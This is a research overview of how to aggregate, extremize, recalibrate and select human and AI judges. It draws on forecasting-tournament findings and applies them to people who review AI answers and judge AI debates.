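*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason why the mean forecast is too cautious. Someone whose evidence justifies 95% can be 30 points too low but at most 5 points too high, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This does not affect the median, and arguably does not affect the average of log-odds. All three methods are still too cautious when people have separate evidence, because each person allows for what they don't know, and others in the group know some of it.

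### How much did this help in the tournament?

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a formula that averages forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the average by a single fitted number. On 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 forecasters, it was more accurate than several widely used rules for combining forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit their project's extremizing methods, which push the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging, compared with about 10% each for training and for working in teams or markets.

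The gain was smaller in the fourth year. The table compares the simple mean with the full method (recency, weights and extremizing) on 136 questions, with Brier scores halved as before. The project placed the top 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, together in elite teams.

| Year 4 forecasters | Simple mean | Full method | Improvement | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams (430 people) | 0.114 | 0.102 | 11% | 1.5 |
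| Superforecaster teams (139 people) | 0.083 | 0.078 | 6% | 1.32 |

Teamwork may explain why these gains fall so far short of 35%. Once teammates have shared their information, their average already reflects most of it and is less overcautious. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, found that a superforecaster team's average often needs little or no extremizing, which they attribute to the information its members share. The smaller multiplier for superforecasters in the table fits that account. But the two estimates come from different years and may use different baselines, so teamwork may be only part of the reason.

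A post titled *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* fairly objects that researchers can choose the multiplier that would have worked best on questions they have already seen. Atanasov and his co-authors provide a test of this with a prediction market in which superforecasters traded. Its unadjusted prices had a Brier score of 0.087. A multiplier of 1.32, which had worked best the year before, improved this to 0.081, and the best multiplier in hindsight, 1.75, would have given 0.079. The previous year's multiplier thus achieved about four fifths of the possible gain, on similar questions and with a similar crowd.

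### Prediction markets or weighted polls?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $100 trades at $30, the market's probability is about 30%. Traders who are surer of their information can bet more, so their views can count for more in the price. This replaces some of the weighting that an organisation would otherwise have to do by formula.

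*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared market prices with combined probability forecasts in the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market when the researchers weighted team members' forecasts by recency and past accuracy and then recalibrated the result. The teams' lead was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

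That market required traders to find one another. A later design used an automated dealer that always quoted a price. In the third year, it scored 0.106, compared with 0.123 for the older design (p = .024). In the fourth year, weighted team polls scored only slightly better than the new markets, and the difference could be due to chance (p = .13). Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices removed most of the remaining gap.

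Markets and polls can also complement each other. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade and state their probabilities. Combining the stated probabilities with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so people had information that their trades did not fully reflect.

Polls have a practical advantage over markets for AI oversight. An organisation can use old questions to learn how to weight people's probabilities, then apply those weights to new questions whose answers nobody knows. A market cannot pay its traders until someone establishes the right answer. With only three reviewers per answer, it would also be slow and have few trades.

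### Extremizing away from the base rate

Moving an average away from 50% makes sense only if 50% was the right starting point. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving it away from the base rate instead. On several public data sets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

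The difference matters for anyone who checks an AI system that is usually right. Suppose 85% of its answers are correct, and reviewers who know this give one answer a 70% chance of being correct. They must have found something suspicious. Doubling their log-odds would raise the probability to 84% and hide their doubt. Doubling the distance in log-odds from the 85% base rate would instead lower the probability to 49%, which would make sense if each reviewer had found a separate reason for doubt. The problem does not arise in debate experiments with two answers in random order, because the base rate is 50%.

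### What if the judges have read the same transcript?

The earlier formula for the error of an average also shows how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges are equally good and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, the effective number of votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.4 are equivalent to about two independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.4) ≈ 2.1). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4).

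This number is also the right multiplier for extremizing in a simple model with well-calibrated judges, balanced questions and bell-shaped errors in the judges' log-odds. For the reviewers who said 60%, 70% and 80%, the multiplier would be 3 and the combined probability 93% if their errors were unrelated. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the multiplier would be 2, which gives the 85% from above. If they all relied on the same evidence and made the same errors, the multiplier would be 1 and the combined probability would stay at 71%.

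Judges of a single debate are probably closer to the last case. Suppose all three trusted a quotation that one debater had taken out of context, and the answer they favour is wrong. Extremizing their combined probability from 71% to 85% then worsens their Brier score from 0.50 to 0.73. If the answer is right, extremizing improves the score only from 0.09 to 0.02. It therefore improves the average score only if answers with this level of support are right more than 78% of the time, halfway between 71% and 85%. An organisation can check whether they are by using questions with known answers before it adopts a multiplier.

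The individual judges may also be overconfident. The novices who judged blood cells at first needed their log-odds multiplied by 0.29. Even if three such people had errors that correlated at only 0.25, which would justify multiplying their average log-odds by 2, the combined multiplier would be 0.29 × 2 = 0.58, so their average should move *towards* 50%.

### How closely do judges' errors match?

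Researchers have measured this for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took repeated votes from the same model. The numbers of effective votes in the last two rows are calculated from the correlations in those rows.

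| Panel | Votes | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| One MiniMax model, asked five times | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| One Qwen3 model, asked five times | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

A majority vote of Kohli's nine model judges was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been unrelated after allowing for the difficulty of each item, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the models by their accuracy raised the vote's accuracy only to 72.2%, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

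Some of this overlap may come from the answer key, which was the majority opinion of 100 people. On ambiguous sentences, nine models could reasonably agree with one another and disagree with a narrow majority. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

More accurate models did not make more independent errors. The three frontier models in the table were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. In a separate comparison, Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, which doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models in the table. Independence is therefore not enough if the added judges are much less accurate.

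An average correlation can also hide errors that only a few judges share. If three members of a panel misjudge the same kind of answer, the average correlation may fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. Hossain and his co-authors suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors and choose a voting rule. Their selection method chose a plain majority vote on all eight of the other data sets they applied it to.

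The evidence for people is much thinner. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the estimate comes from simulated panels that draw labels from the pooled answers of 100 people, not from tracking which individuals made the same errors. The same 100 people also defined the right answer, so no wrong answer could be more popular than the right one. That makes people's errors look more independent than they may be.

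No one appears to have directly measured how correlated errors are among people who judge AI debates. In Carro's experiment, three-person votes improved accuracy about as much as they would if the judges' errors were unrelated, but 72 groups are too few to rule out a substantial correlation. A research team could measure it cheaply by having several judges read each transcript, recording every verdict and counting how often pairs of judges make the same mistake.

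### Pooling votes on the hidden stories

The best result for pooled human judgments of AI debates comes from an appendix by Khan and colleagues. They had four to eight judgments in each format for each of their 47 test questions, and calculated afterwards what answer the combined judgments would have given. They tried four rules for combining them: follow the most confident judge, take a majority, weight votes by confidence, or weight votes by confidence squared.

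All four rules improved accuracy in every format. The confidence-weighted rules did best, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy. If five judges were each right 88% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right 98.6% of the time, so the judges' errors seem to have overlapped surprisingly little.

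In interactive sessions, however, each judge's questions shaped the debate, so two judges answering the same question could see different arguments and quotations. Khan and his co-authors leave open whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debater's. If it mainly corrected the debater's, pooling would help less when several people read the same transcript, and an organisation might do better to run a new debate for each judge.

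The numbers are also rough. With 47 questions, 98% accuracy means about one wrong answer, and the researchers picked out the best of four rules after seeing the results. Pooling gives an answer to every question, unlike setting aside doubtful verdicts, but it takes several times as many judgments.

### Correcting each judge with a fitted curve

An organisation can correct a judge's probabilities without training her or even telling her. It collects her probabilities on questions whose answers are known, fits a curve relating her stated confidence to how often she is right, and uses that curve to adjust her later probabilities. A common choice of curve, which the blood-cell researchers also used, multiplies her stated log-odds by a number a and adds a number b.

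The chemistry reviewer was right on 60% of her 60% answers and 75% of her 90% answers. The curve through those two points has a = 0.39 and b = 0.25. It leaves 60% unchanged and lowers 90% to 75%. It also gives values for levels she has not used, such as 69% for a stated 80% and 88% for a stated 99%. With only 20 answers at each level, a and b are both uncertain, and the value for 99% is little more than a guess.

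When a reviewer works alone, correcting her overconfidence changes her probabilities but not her verdicts. In a group, it can also change the verdict, because overconfidence gives her too much influence on the average. Suppose she gives an answer a 90% chance of being right, and two well-calibrated colleagues give it 30% and 35%. Averaging their log-odds gives 56%, so the group accepts the answer. If the organisation first corrects her 90% to 75%, the average is 47% and the group rejects it.

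The order of recalibrating and averaging also matters. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared recalibrating before and after averaging, and averaging probabilities and log-odds. Among the methods that used the same recalibration curve for everyone, correcting individual judgments first and then averaging their log-odds did best. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. Allowing for differences between individuals raised the improvement only to 28.2%. An organisation with few marked answers per reviewer could therefore begin with one curve for the whole team.

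Such a curve corrects a habit, so it stops working if the habit or the questions change. A curve fitted to Khan's judges, for example, would not suit the COVID-19 judges. A curve also cannot single out an answer on which every judge trusted the same misleading quotation.

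## Can good judges be identified in advance?

An organisation can identify good forecasters fairly reliably from their record on about 100 questions. General tests of intelligence and knowledge predict accuracy only weakly, but a specialised one-hour test predicts it much better. People who judge debates seem to differ less in skill than forecasters do, so luck accounts for more of the best judging records.

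Correcting a reviewer's confidence does not help her find mistakes in an AI's answer. An organisation with many candidates could instead look for people who already judge well, provided that they continue to do so.

### The superforecasters' second year

After the tournament's first year, the Good Judgment Project took the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people into five elite teams. If their first-year scores had been due to luck, their second-year scores should have moved back towards the average. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that they did. The table gives Brier scores for Year 2, halved as before.

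| Year 2 forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks of a question, the superforecasters had a skill score of 62%, compared with 44% for the trained teams. The superforecasters were more accurate in the first week than the trained teams were in the middle weeks.

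Besides being selected for their accuracy, the superforecasters had able colleagues and a flattering title, and they worked much harder. On average they answered 95 questions and made 7.8 forecasts on each, or about 740 forecasts per person. Members of ordinary teams answered 61 questions and made 1.6 forecasts on each, or about 100 per person. Frequent revision cannot easily explain the superforecasters' lead in the first week, when there had been little time to revise, but effort and able colleagues might. A comparison group of top forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams would have separated these explanations, but Mellers and her co-authors describe none.

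### How long a record is enough?

Past accuracy predicts a forecaster's later accuracy better than any other factor, according to Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. Even a short record is informative. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people who forecast in both years of a tournament, excluding superforecasters. After 25 questions had closed, of which people had attempted 15 on average, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The best group remained more accurate over the other 174 questions, by nearly two standard deviations of individual forecasters' scores. Part of that gap may reflect training and teamwork, which only some of the forecasters had.

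The reliability of a record is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them and not luck. The researchers' estimate for the whole tournament was 0.88. If that applies to a record of all 199 questions, a standard formula gives the reliability of a record of k questions as

k ÷ (k + 27).

This comes to 48% for 25 questions and 79% for 100. Reaching 80% takes about 110 questions, or about 65 if the 0.88 applies to the average of 121 questions that people attempted. A former participant in the project also says, in a newsletter post on *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell skill from lucky guesses.

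The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much selection contributed to the superforecasters' success. In Year 1, the average forecaster answered 48 questions, which gives a reliability of 64%. People with outstanding records of that length should on average lose about a third of their lead the next year. The superforecasters apparently lost none, so something else must have made up the difference. This may have been the company of other top forecasters, extra effort, or simply working in a team. Only three of the 12 first-year groups worked in teams, so 45 of the 60 superforecasters had not been in a team before.

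On this estimate, selection accounts for roughly two thirds of the superforecasters' lead over the average forecaster. The share would be higher if the top forecasters had answered more questions than average in Year 1. An organisation that picked its best reviewers and left them working alone should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the superforecasters' full lead.

### Can tests replace a long record?

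In their later study, Mellers and colleagues compared forecasters' accuracy over two years with their results on the tests they had taken before starting. In the table, a positive correlation means people with more of the trait or behaviour were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, Year 1 and Year 2 tests | 0.18 and 0.20 |
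| Resisting an obvious wrong answer (cognitive reflection test) | 0.15 |
| Willingness to consider opposing evidence | 0.10 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters (a correlation of 0.31). Adding training, teamwork and behaviour during the tournament raised this to about 41% (a correlation of 0.64), but an organisation cannot observe how candidates work until it has hired them. The strongest predictor was how often people revised their forecasts. It no longer predicted accuracy when the researchers scored only first forecasts, and a reviewer who judges a finished answer once has no later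 news to respond to.

These tests might predict more in a less select group, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot separate good candidates from average ones. The forecasters averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, almost the same as students at MIT, and at least 86% of them got each numeracy question right.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a forecasting tournament. Intelligence may matter most at the start. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between pattern-puzzle scores and accuracy was 0.22 over the first 50 questions and 0.10 over the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some differences in ability. An intelligence test is therefore most useful for choosing among people who have no record yet.

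Building a record is slow. The project identified superforecasters by their rank after a season of about nine months, usually with more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein's team at the Forecasting Research Institute, presents a one-hour alternative that explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. The test's tasks measure skills such as using base rates and updating a probability when new evidence arrives. These skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

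The test also includes real forecasting questions. According to *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, the candidate answers each one with five increasing values of a future quantity, which together show how likely they think different outcomes are. The candidate finishes in an hour, but the organisation has to wait a month or more to score these questions. The newsletter post reports that the other tasks alone explain about 40% of the differences in accuracy, and the whole test over 60%. The paper's figure for the whole test is 75%, possibly because the post describes an earlier version.

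To compare these methods, suppose an organisation hires the top-scoring fifth of its candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, the average hire will be more accurate than the average candidate by 1.4 standard deviations times the correlation between scores and accuracy.

| Basis for choosing | Correlation with accuracy | Lead of the top fifth (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness | 0.31 | 0.4 |
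| Forecasting Proficiency Test, without forecasting questions | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| Forecasting Proficiency Test, complete | 0.77–0.87 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Record on 25 questions | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Record on 100 questions | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The rows describe different groups of people, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, a good specialised test seems to identify good judges about as well as a fairly long track record does.

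According to the newsletter post, the test identifies the worst forecasters better than the best. Only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organisation that accepted only the top quarter would have turned away a third of them. The test may still be good enough for an organisation that mainly wants to avoid unreliable reviewers. But it predicts forecasting accuracy, and a person can forecast well without being good at spotting a flaw in a fluent argument.

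### How much do debate judges differ?

In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 84% of the time on average. Each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, and two members of the research team were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. But each judge had only a few debates, so luck may explain some of the difference.

Suppose every judge had a true accuracy of 84%. The chance that a given judge would get 18 debates in a row right is 0.84¹⁸, or about 4%. There were 154 debates, so at most eight of the 19 participants could have judged 18 or more. Among eight equally good judges, two or more would have perfect records only about 4% of the time. If the two researchers split their 36 debates about evenly, their success was probably not all luck. They had also helped to design the game, which may have taught them what to look for.

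The 90% records are easier to explain by chance. With 154 debates and 19 participants, the average was about eight each. A judge with a true accuracy of 84% would get all eight right 25% of the time, and at least nine out of ten right 51% of the time. Even if all the judges had been equally good, several would have reached 90%.

Michael's team also fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between judges from chance. The table shows the model's estimates converted into accuracy. "Weaker" and "stronger" mean one standard deviation below and above the typical judge.

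| Format | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

These are rough estimates from fewer than 160 sessions in each format. They suggest that the choice of judge matters least in human debates, where the opponent helps the judge find flaws.

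Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI advisers. Their judges' accuracy and Brier scores varied less in debates than in consultancies. Most of the variation in consultancies came from sessions where the consultant defended the wrong answer. An organisation therefore has more to gain from selecting its reviewers carefully if each one talks to a single AI system than if they judge debates.

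When judges differ little, it takes longer to find the good ones. In human debates, the spread in the table is about 5.5 percentage points on either side of the typical judge. The variance of a single verdict is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134, so the reliability of a record of k debates is

0.055² ÷ (0.055² + 0.134 ÷ k).

This gives 29% for 18 debates and 69% for 100, and reaching 80% would take about 180. Judges differ more in human consultancies, so reaching 80% there would take only about 45 sessions. Scoring judges' probabilities instead of counting right answers might reduce the number of debates or sessions needed, since a probability carries more information than a verdict.

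### Choosing judges when nobody knows the answers

An organisation may not have 180 questions with known answers. To imitate that situation, Khan and colleagues chose their judges without using the right answers. After each recruit had judged 24 questions, the researchers dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. The researchers later found that ranking the recruits by accuracy gave a very similar order to ranking them by agreement.

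Agreement works because good judges tend to agree on the right answer. On a question with two answers, suppose a judge is right with probability p, the majority of the other judges is right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. The judge then agrees with the majority with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the majority is right 95% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy will agree with it 86% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy only 68% of the time. But choosing judges by their agreement with the majority fails when most judges share a misconception. In Carro's experiment, groups of three in which most members held a false belief about the topic reached the right majority verdict only 42% of the time. The better judge would agree with such a majority 44% of the time and the worse judge 47%, so the organisation would slightly prefer the worse judge.

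Forecasting researchers use a related method, which scores each person against the crowd's combined forecast before anyone knows the outcome. According to the newsletter post, these scores evaluate forecasters almost as well as scores based on real outcomes. They carry the same risk, because a forecaster who correctly disagrees with the crowd gets a poor score. An organisation could reduce the risk by including some questions with known answers, especially ones that people often get wrong.

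### Are accurate judges also well calibrated?

The superforecasters were identified in advance as good judges. Mellers and colleagues compared them with people who had taken the probability course and worked in ordinary teams. Judging by the test statistics, the superforecasters were ahead by about 1.6 standard deviations in calibration and 0.6 in resolution. The calibration lead is probably exaggerated, because the superforecasters had made several times as many forecasts, so chance distorted their calibration scores less.

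The project had also chosen most of them by their Brier scores, which reward calibration directly. Choosing by accuracy alone would give similar but not identical results. In the study of 743 forecasters, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of days on which a person's forecast was on the right side of 50%, but two equally accurate judges can still differ in calibration.

Khan's study does not show whether selecting judges improves calibration, because the judges received calibration training after they were selected. In earlier training, the judges saw a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many wrongly concluded that they should always claim the highest confidence. The researchers then removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. That game may have contributed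 to the caution they later showed in debates.

Selection can also make a well-calibrated judge look underconfident. Suppose a judge gets all 18 of her human debates right with an average confidence of 90%, so she appears underconfident by 10 points. A record of 18 debates has a reliability of only 29%, so the best estimate of her true accuracy is about 84% + 0.29 × 16 points, or 89%. Her confidence is almost equal to that estimate, and an organisation that told her to be more confident would make her overconfident. After choosing its judges, an organisation should measure their calibration on questions it didn't use to select them.

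## How do the gains compare, and which would carry over to judging AI outputs?

In the tournament, joining a team raised forecasters' skill scores by nearly twice as much as the short course did, and superforecaster teams scored well above ordinary trained teams. Debate's gain was about as large as the gain from joining a team, but its judges started out worse than a coin flip. Of the tournament methods, the course seems most likely to help people who judge AI outputs, because it mostly made forecasts less erratic and did not depend on fresh news. Choosing people by their track records should carry over too, but only where an organisation has enough questions with known answers.

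### The gains on one scale

In the table, a skill score of zero means doing as well as always answering 50%. The "without" column shows a comparison group for the first four rows, a plain average of the same forecasts for the fifth, and the same people beforehand for the rest. The figures for Years 1 and 2 come from the middle two weeks of each question.

| Method | Skill without it | Skill with it | Gain in points |
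|---|---|---|---|
| Course, working alone (Year 1) | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| Team, no course (Year 1) | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| Team and course (Year 1) | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Superforecaster team instead of a trained team (Year 2) | 44% | 62% | 18 |
| Weighting and extremizing a team average (Year 4) | 54% | 59% | 5 |
| Personal calibration summary (hard art slides) | −17% | −4% | 14 |
| Art history lecture (hard art slides) | −15% | 7% | 22 |
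| Debate (COVID-19 claims) | −9% | 8% | 16 |
| Consultancy (COVID-19 claims) | −6% | −34% | −28 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ by a point from what the columns beside them would give. Students who got no training on the art slides still gained five points, so the summary and the lecture account for only part of the gains among students who received them. In Year 2, the course improved scores by 6 points, being on a team by 14, and both together by 22, much as in Year 1.

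The last column doesn't rank the methods fairly because their starting points differed. Judges in the debate experiment started with a skill score of −9%, so they could have gained nine of their 16 points by answering 50% every time. The percentage reduction in Brier score is a fairer comparison. Superforecaster teams had a Brier score 32% lower than trained teams. Joining a team reduced the score by 18%, debate by 15% and the course by 10%.

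The questions also differ. Some tournament questions had more than two possible answers, so their scores are slightly less comparable. More importantly, forecasters could earn a good score by expecting little to happen. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) took yes-or-no questions from the tournament that stayed open for at most 180 days and reworded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They estimate that change happened about 19% of the time. Someone who answered 19% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.153, a skill of 39% relative to always answering 50%.

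Thirty days before the outcome, untrained forecasters working alone scored 0.21 on these questions and trained ones 0.19, both worse than the 19% rule. Trained teams scored 0.14, about 10% better than the rule, and superforecasters scored 0.08, about 50% better. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because nobody knew the 19% figure in advance, but it means that a trained team's 40% and a debate judge's 8% are much closer than they look. The COVID-19 judges' scores may have benefited in the same way, depending on how many of the claims were true.

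Debate scored 42 points higher than consultancy, but most of that gap came from the harm consultancy did. When the adviser was usually right, hearing both sides instead lowered the skill of Recchia's participants from about 34% to 25%, assuming their scores use the scale that seems likely.

### Bias, noise and missing information

Satopää and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the tournament methods worked. Their model splits a forecaster's error into bias, noise and missing information. They illustrate it with a forecaster who estimates the chance of two heads as someone tosses a fair coin twice.

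A forecaster judging whether two fair coin tosses both landed heads should say 25% if she knows nothing about the tosses, for an average Brier score of 0.188. If she learns how the first toss landed, she should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. This extra information improves her average score to 0.125.

Bias is a consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 60% after a head, and her score worsens slightly to 0.130.

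Noise is variation in her forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose she hears about two tosses and believes both count, but only one does. She forecasts 100% if both were heads and 0% otherwise. She has as much information as before, but her Brier score doubles to 0.250, which is worse than if she had known nothing.

Being more cautious would repair most of that damage. If she realised that one toss was irrelevant but did not know which, her best forecasts would be 50% after two heads, 25% after one and 0% after none, for a score of 0.156. To get back to 0.125, she would have to ignore the irrelevant toss. Noise therefore makes forecasts too extreme and also makes it harder to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. A statistical correction can fix only the first problem.

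For real events, the model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and that each forecaster has her own reading of it, Z. Both follow a bell curve, and Z* has a variance of 1. Then

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*;
- information = covariance of Z and Z*;
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

The forecaster is unaware of her bias and noise, so she states the probability that would be correct if she had neither. That probability is Φ(Z ÷ √(1 − information)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In this model, ordinary overconfidence counts as noise, and "bias" means only a general lean towards "yes" or "no".

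### What did each method reduce?

The three parts interact, so the effect of removing one depends on how much of the others remains. Satopää and his co-authors calculated each part's effect in all six possible orders of changing them and took the average. The table shows how much each part contributed to each method's improvement thirty days before the outcome.

| Method | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
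|---|---|---|---|
| Course, working alone | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Course, in teams | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Team, no course | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Team, with course | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecaster team instead of a trained team | 30% | 19% | 51% |

The Good Judgment Project designed its course to correct biases such as ignoring base rates, but nearly all of the gain came from lower noise. The researchers suspect that the course helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. Someone who has learned that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means 9 to 1 is less likely to use the two interchangeably. Lower noise would also explain why the course improved resolution more clearly than calibration.

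Bias was harder to reduce. The model's estimates imply that untrained people working alone put the chance of change at about 38% on average, twice its actual frequency, while superforecasters put it at about 21%. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The project had told teams to question one another's reasoning, and members who could see one another's forecasts had a reason to avoid wild ones. The superforecasters' lower noise is partly due to how the project chose them, since an erratic forecaster would have been very unlikely to reach the top 2%.

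Information made the smallest contribution to the teams' advantage, so sharing news may not be the main reason forecasters gained from discussion. Its contribution grew as the deadline approached and more news came out. Sharing a relevant article can also reduce noise if a colleague relies on it instead of something irrelevant. Still, the estimates suggest that second-guessing and accountability helped the teams at least as much as new facts did.

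These shares are approximate. For trained forecasters who joined teams, the model accounts for an 18% improvement, but their scores actually improved by about 26%. The model also predicted the data about as well without differences in information between the groups, so its estimates of information are less certain than its estimates of noise. The researchers accept that "noise" could include systematic effects that their model misses, though the model recovered the right values from simulated data.

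The same model helps explain why averaging is less useful for judges who have all read the same text. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. But it doesn't remove noise that pushes every reviewer in the same direction, such as unearned trust in a long explanation.

Nobody appears to have fitted the model to judgments of debates, but the coin example suggests what the result would be. A consultant's randomly chosen side reveals no more about the truth than the irrelevant toss does, so a judge who moves towards it adds noise. The COVID-19 judges sided with 63% of the consultants who were wrong, which would explain why they did so much worse than chance. Debate removes this source of noise because both answers have an advocate.

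### Feedback when nobody knows the answer

Tournament forecasters saw their Brier scores as questions closed. Mellers and colleagues point out that earlier studies found good calibration among meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get clear, repeated feedback. But a reviewer who accepts an AI's answer to a hard question may never learn whether it was right.

When an overseer's real judgements can't be scored, an organisation can give her test items with known answers. People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI can't be scored on it yet either, because the outcome is too far away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes scoring them on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead and giving more weight to those who do well, but adds that nobody yet knows how well such records predict accuracy on distant questions.

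Its own review of the evidence gives a reason for doubt. When superforecasters predicted progress on AI benchmarks, they were still underestimating it in the second year, while machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. The superforecasters had excellent records in geopolitics but still made a consistent error in another field. Overseers who do well on test items may likewise make consistent errors on the real work if the test items are easier, which they probably will be, because someone had to be able to settle their answers.

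A shortage of known outcomes most limits selection and weighting people by their records, because both need roughly 100 marked answers per person. The course needs no marked answers after people have taken it.

Experience may also teach reviewers how far to trust a particular AI. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people saw an AI's confidence over many trials. The researchers made that confidence too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In every condition, people adjusted to it and became more accurate and better calibrated. Presumably they would have to learn again for a new model whose confidence related differently to its accuracy.

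Feedback that ranks people can encourage them to overstate their confidence. About ten days before a question closed, superforecasters began to put the chance of change too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were competing for first place. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% but reports 0.5% worsens her expected score, but 95% of the time she gains slightly, and with luck she finishes first. An organisation that ranks its reviewers on a leaderboard could give them the same incentive.

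### Looking things up

Forecasters could read anything public. Most overseers can consult less than that but more than the judges in debate experiments, who either saw only the quotations the debaters chose or were told not to search. The chemistry reviewer can search the web, but she may not understand what she finds. Recchia's freelancers did their own research and were still right slightly less often than the AI they were checking.

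Restricted access hurts teams most, because their members would have no new facts to share. Based on the model's estimates, teams would lose the part of their gain that comes from information, about a fifth or less, and could keep much of the rest by criticising one another's reasoning. But an organisation cannot count on this, because Carro's judges gained nothing from their short discussions.

### Time to revise

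Tournament forecasters could revise their forecasts for months, but a reviewer usually judges a finished answer once. The sessions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes each.

Forecasts from the first week of a question are a better guide to such conditions, because little news had come out and people had hardly begun to revise their forecasts. The table compares the gains in that week with the gains in the middle weeks.

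| Gain in skill points | First week | Middle two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Course, working alone, Year 1 | 8 | 8 |
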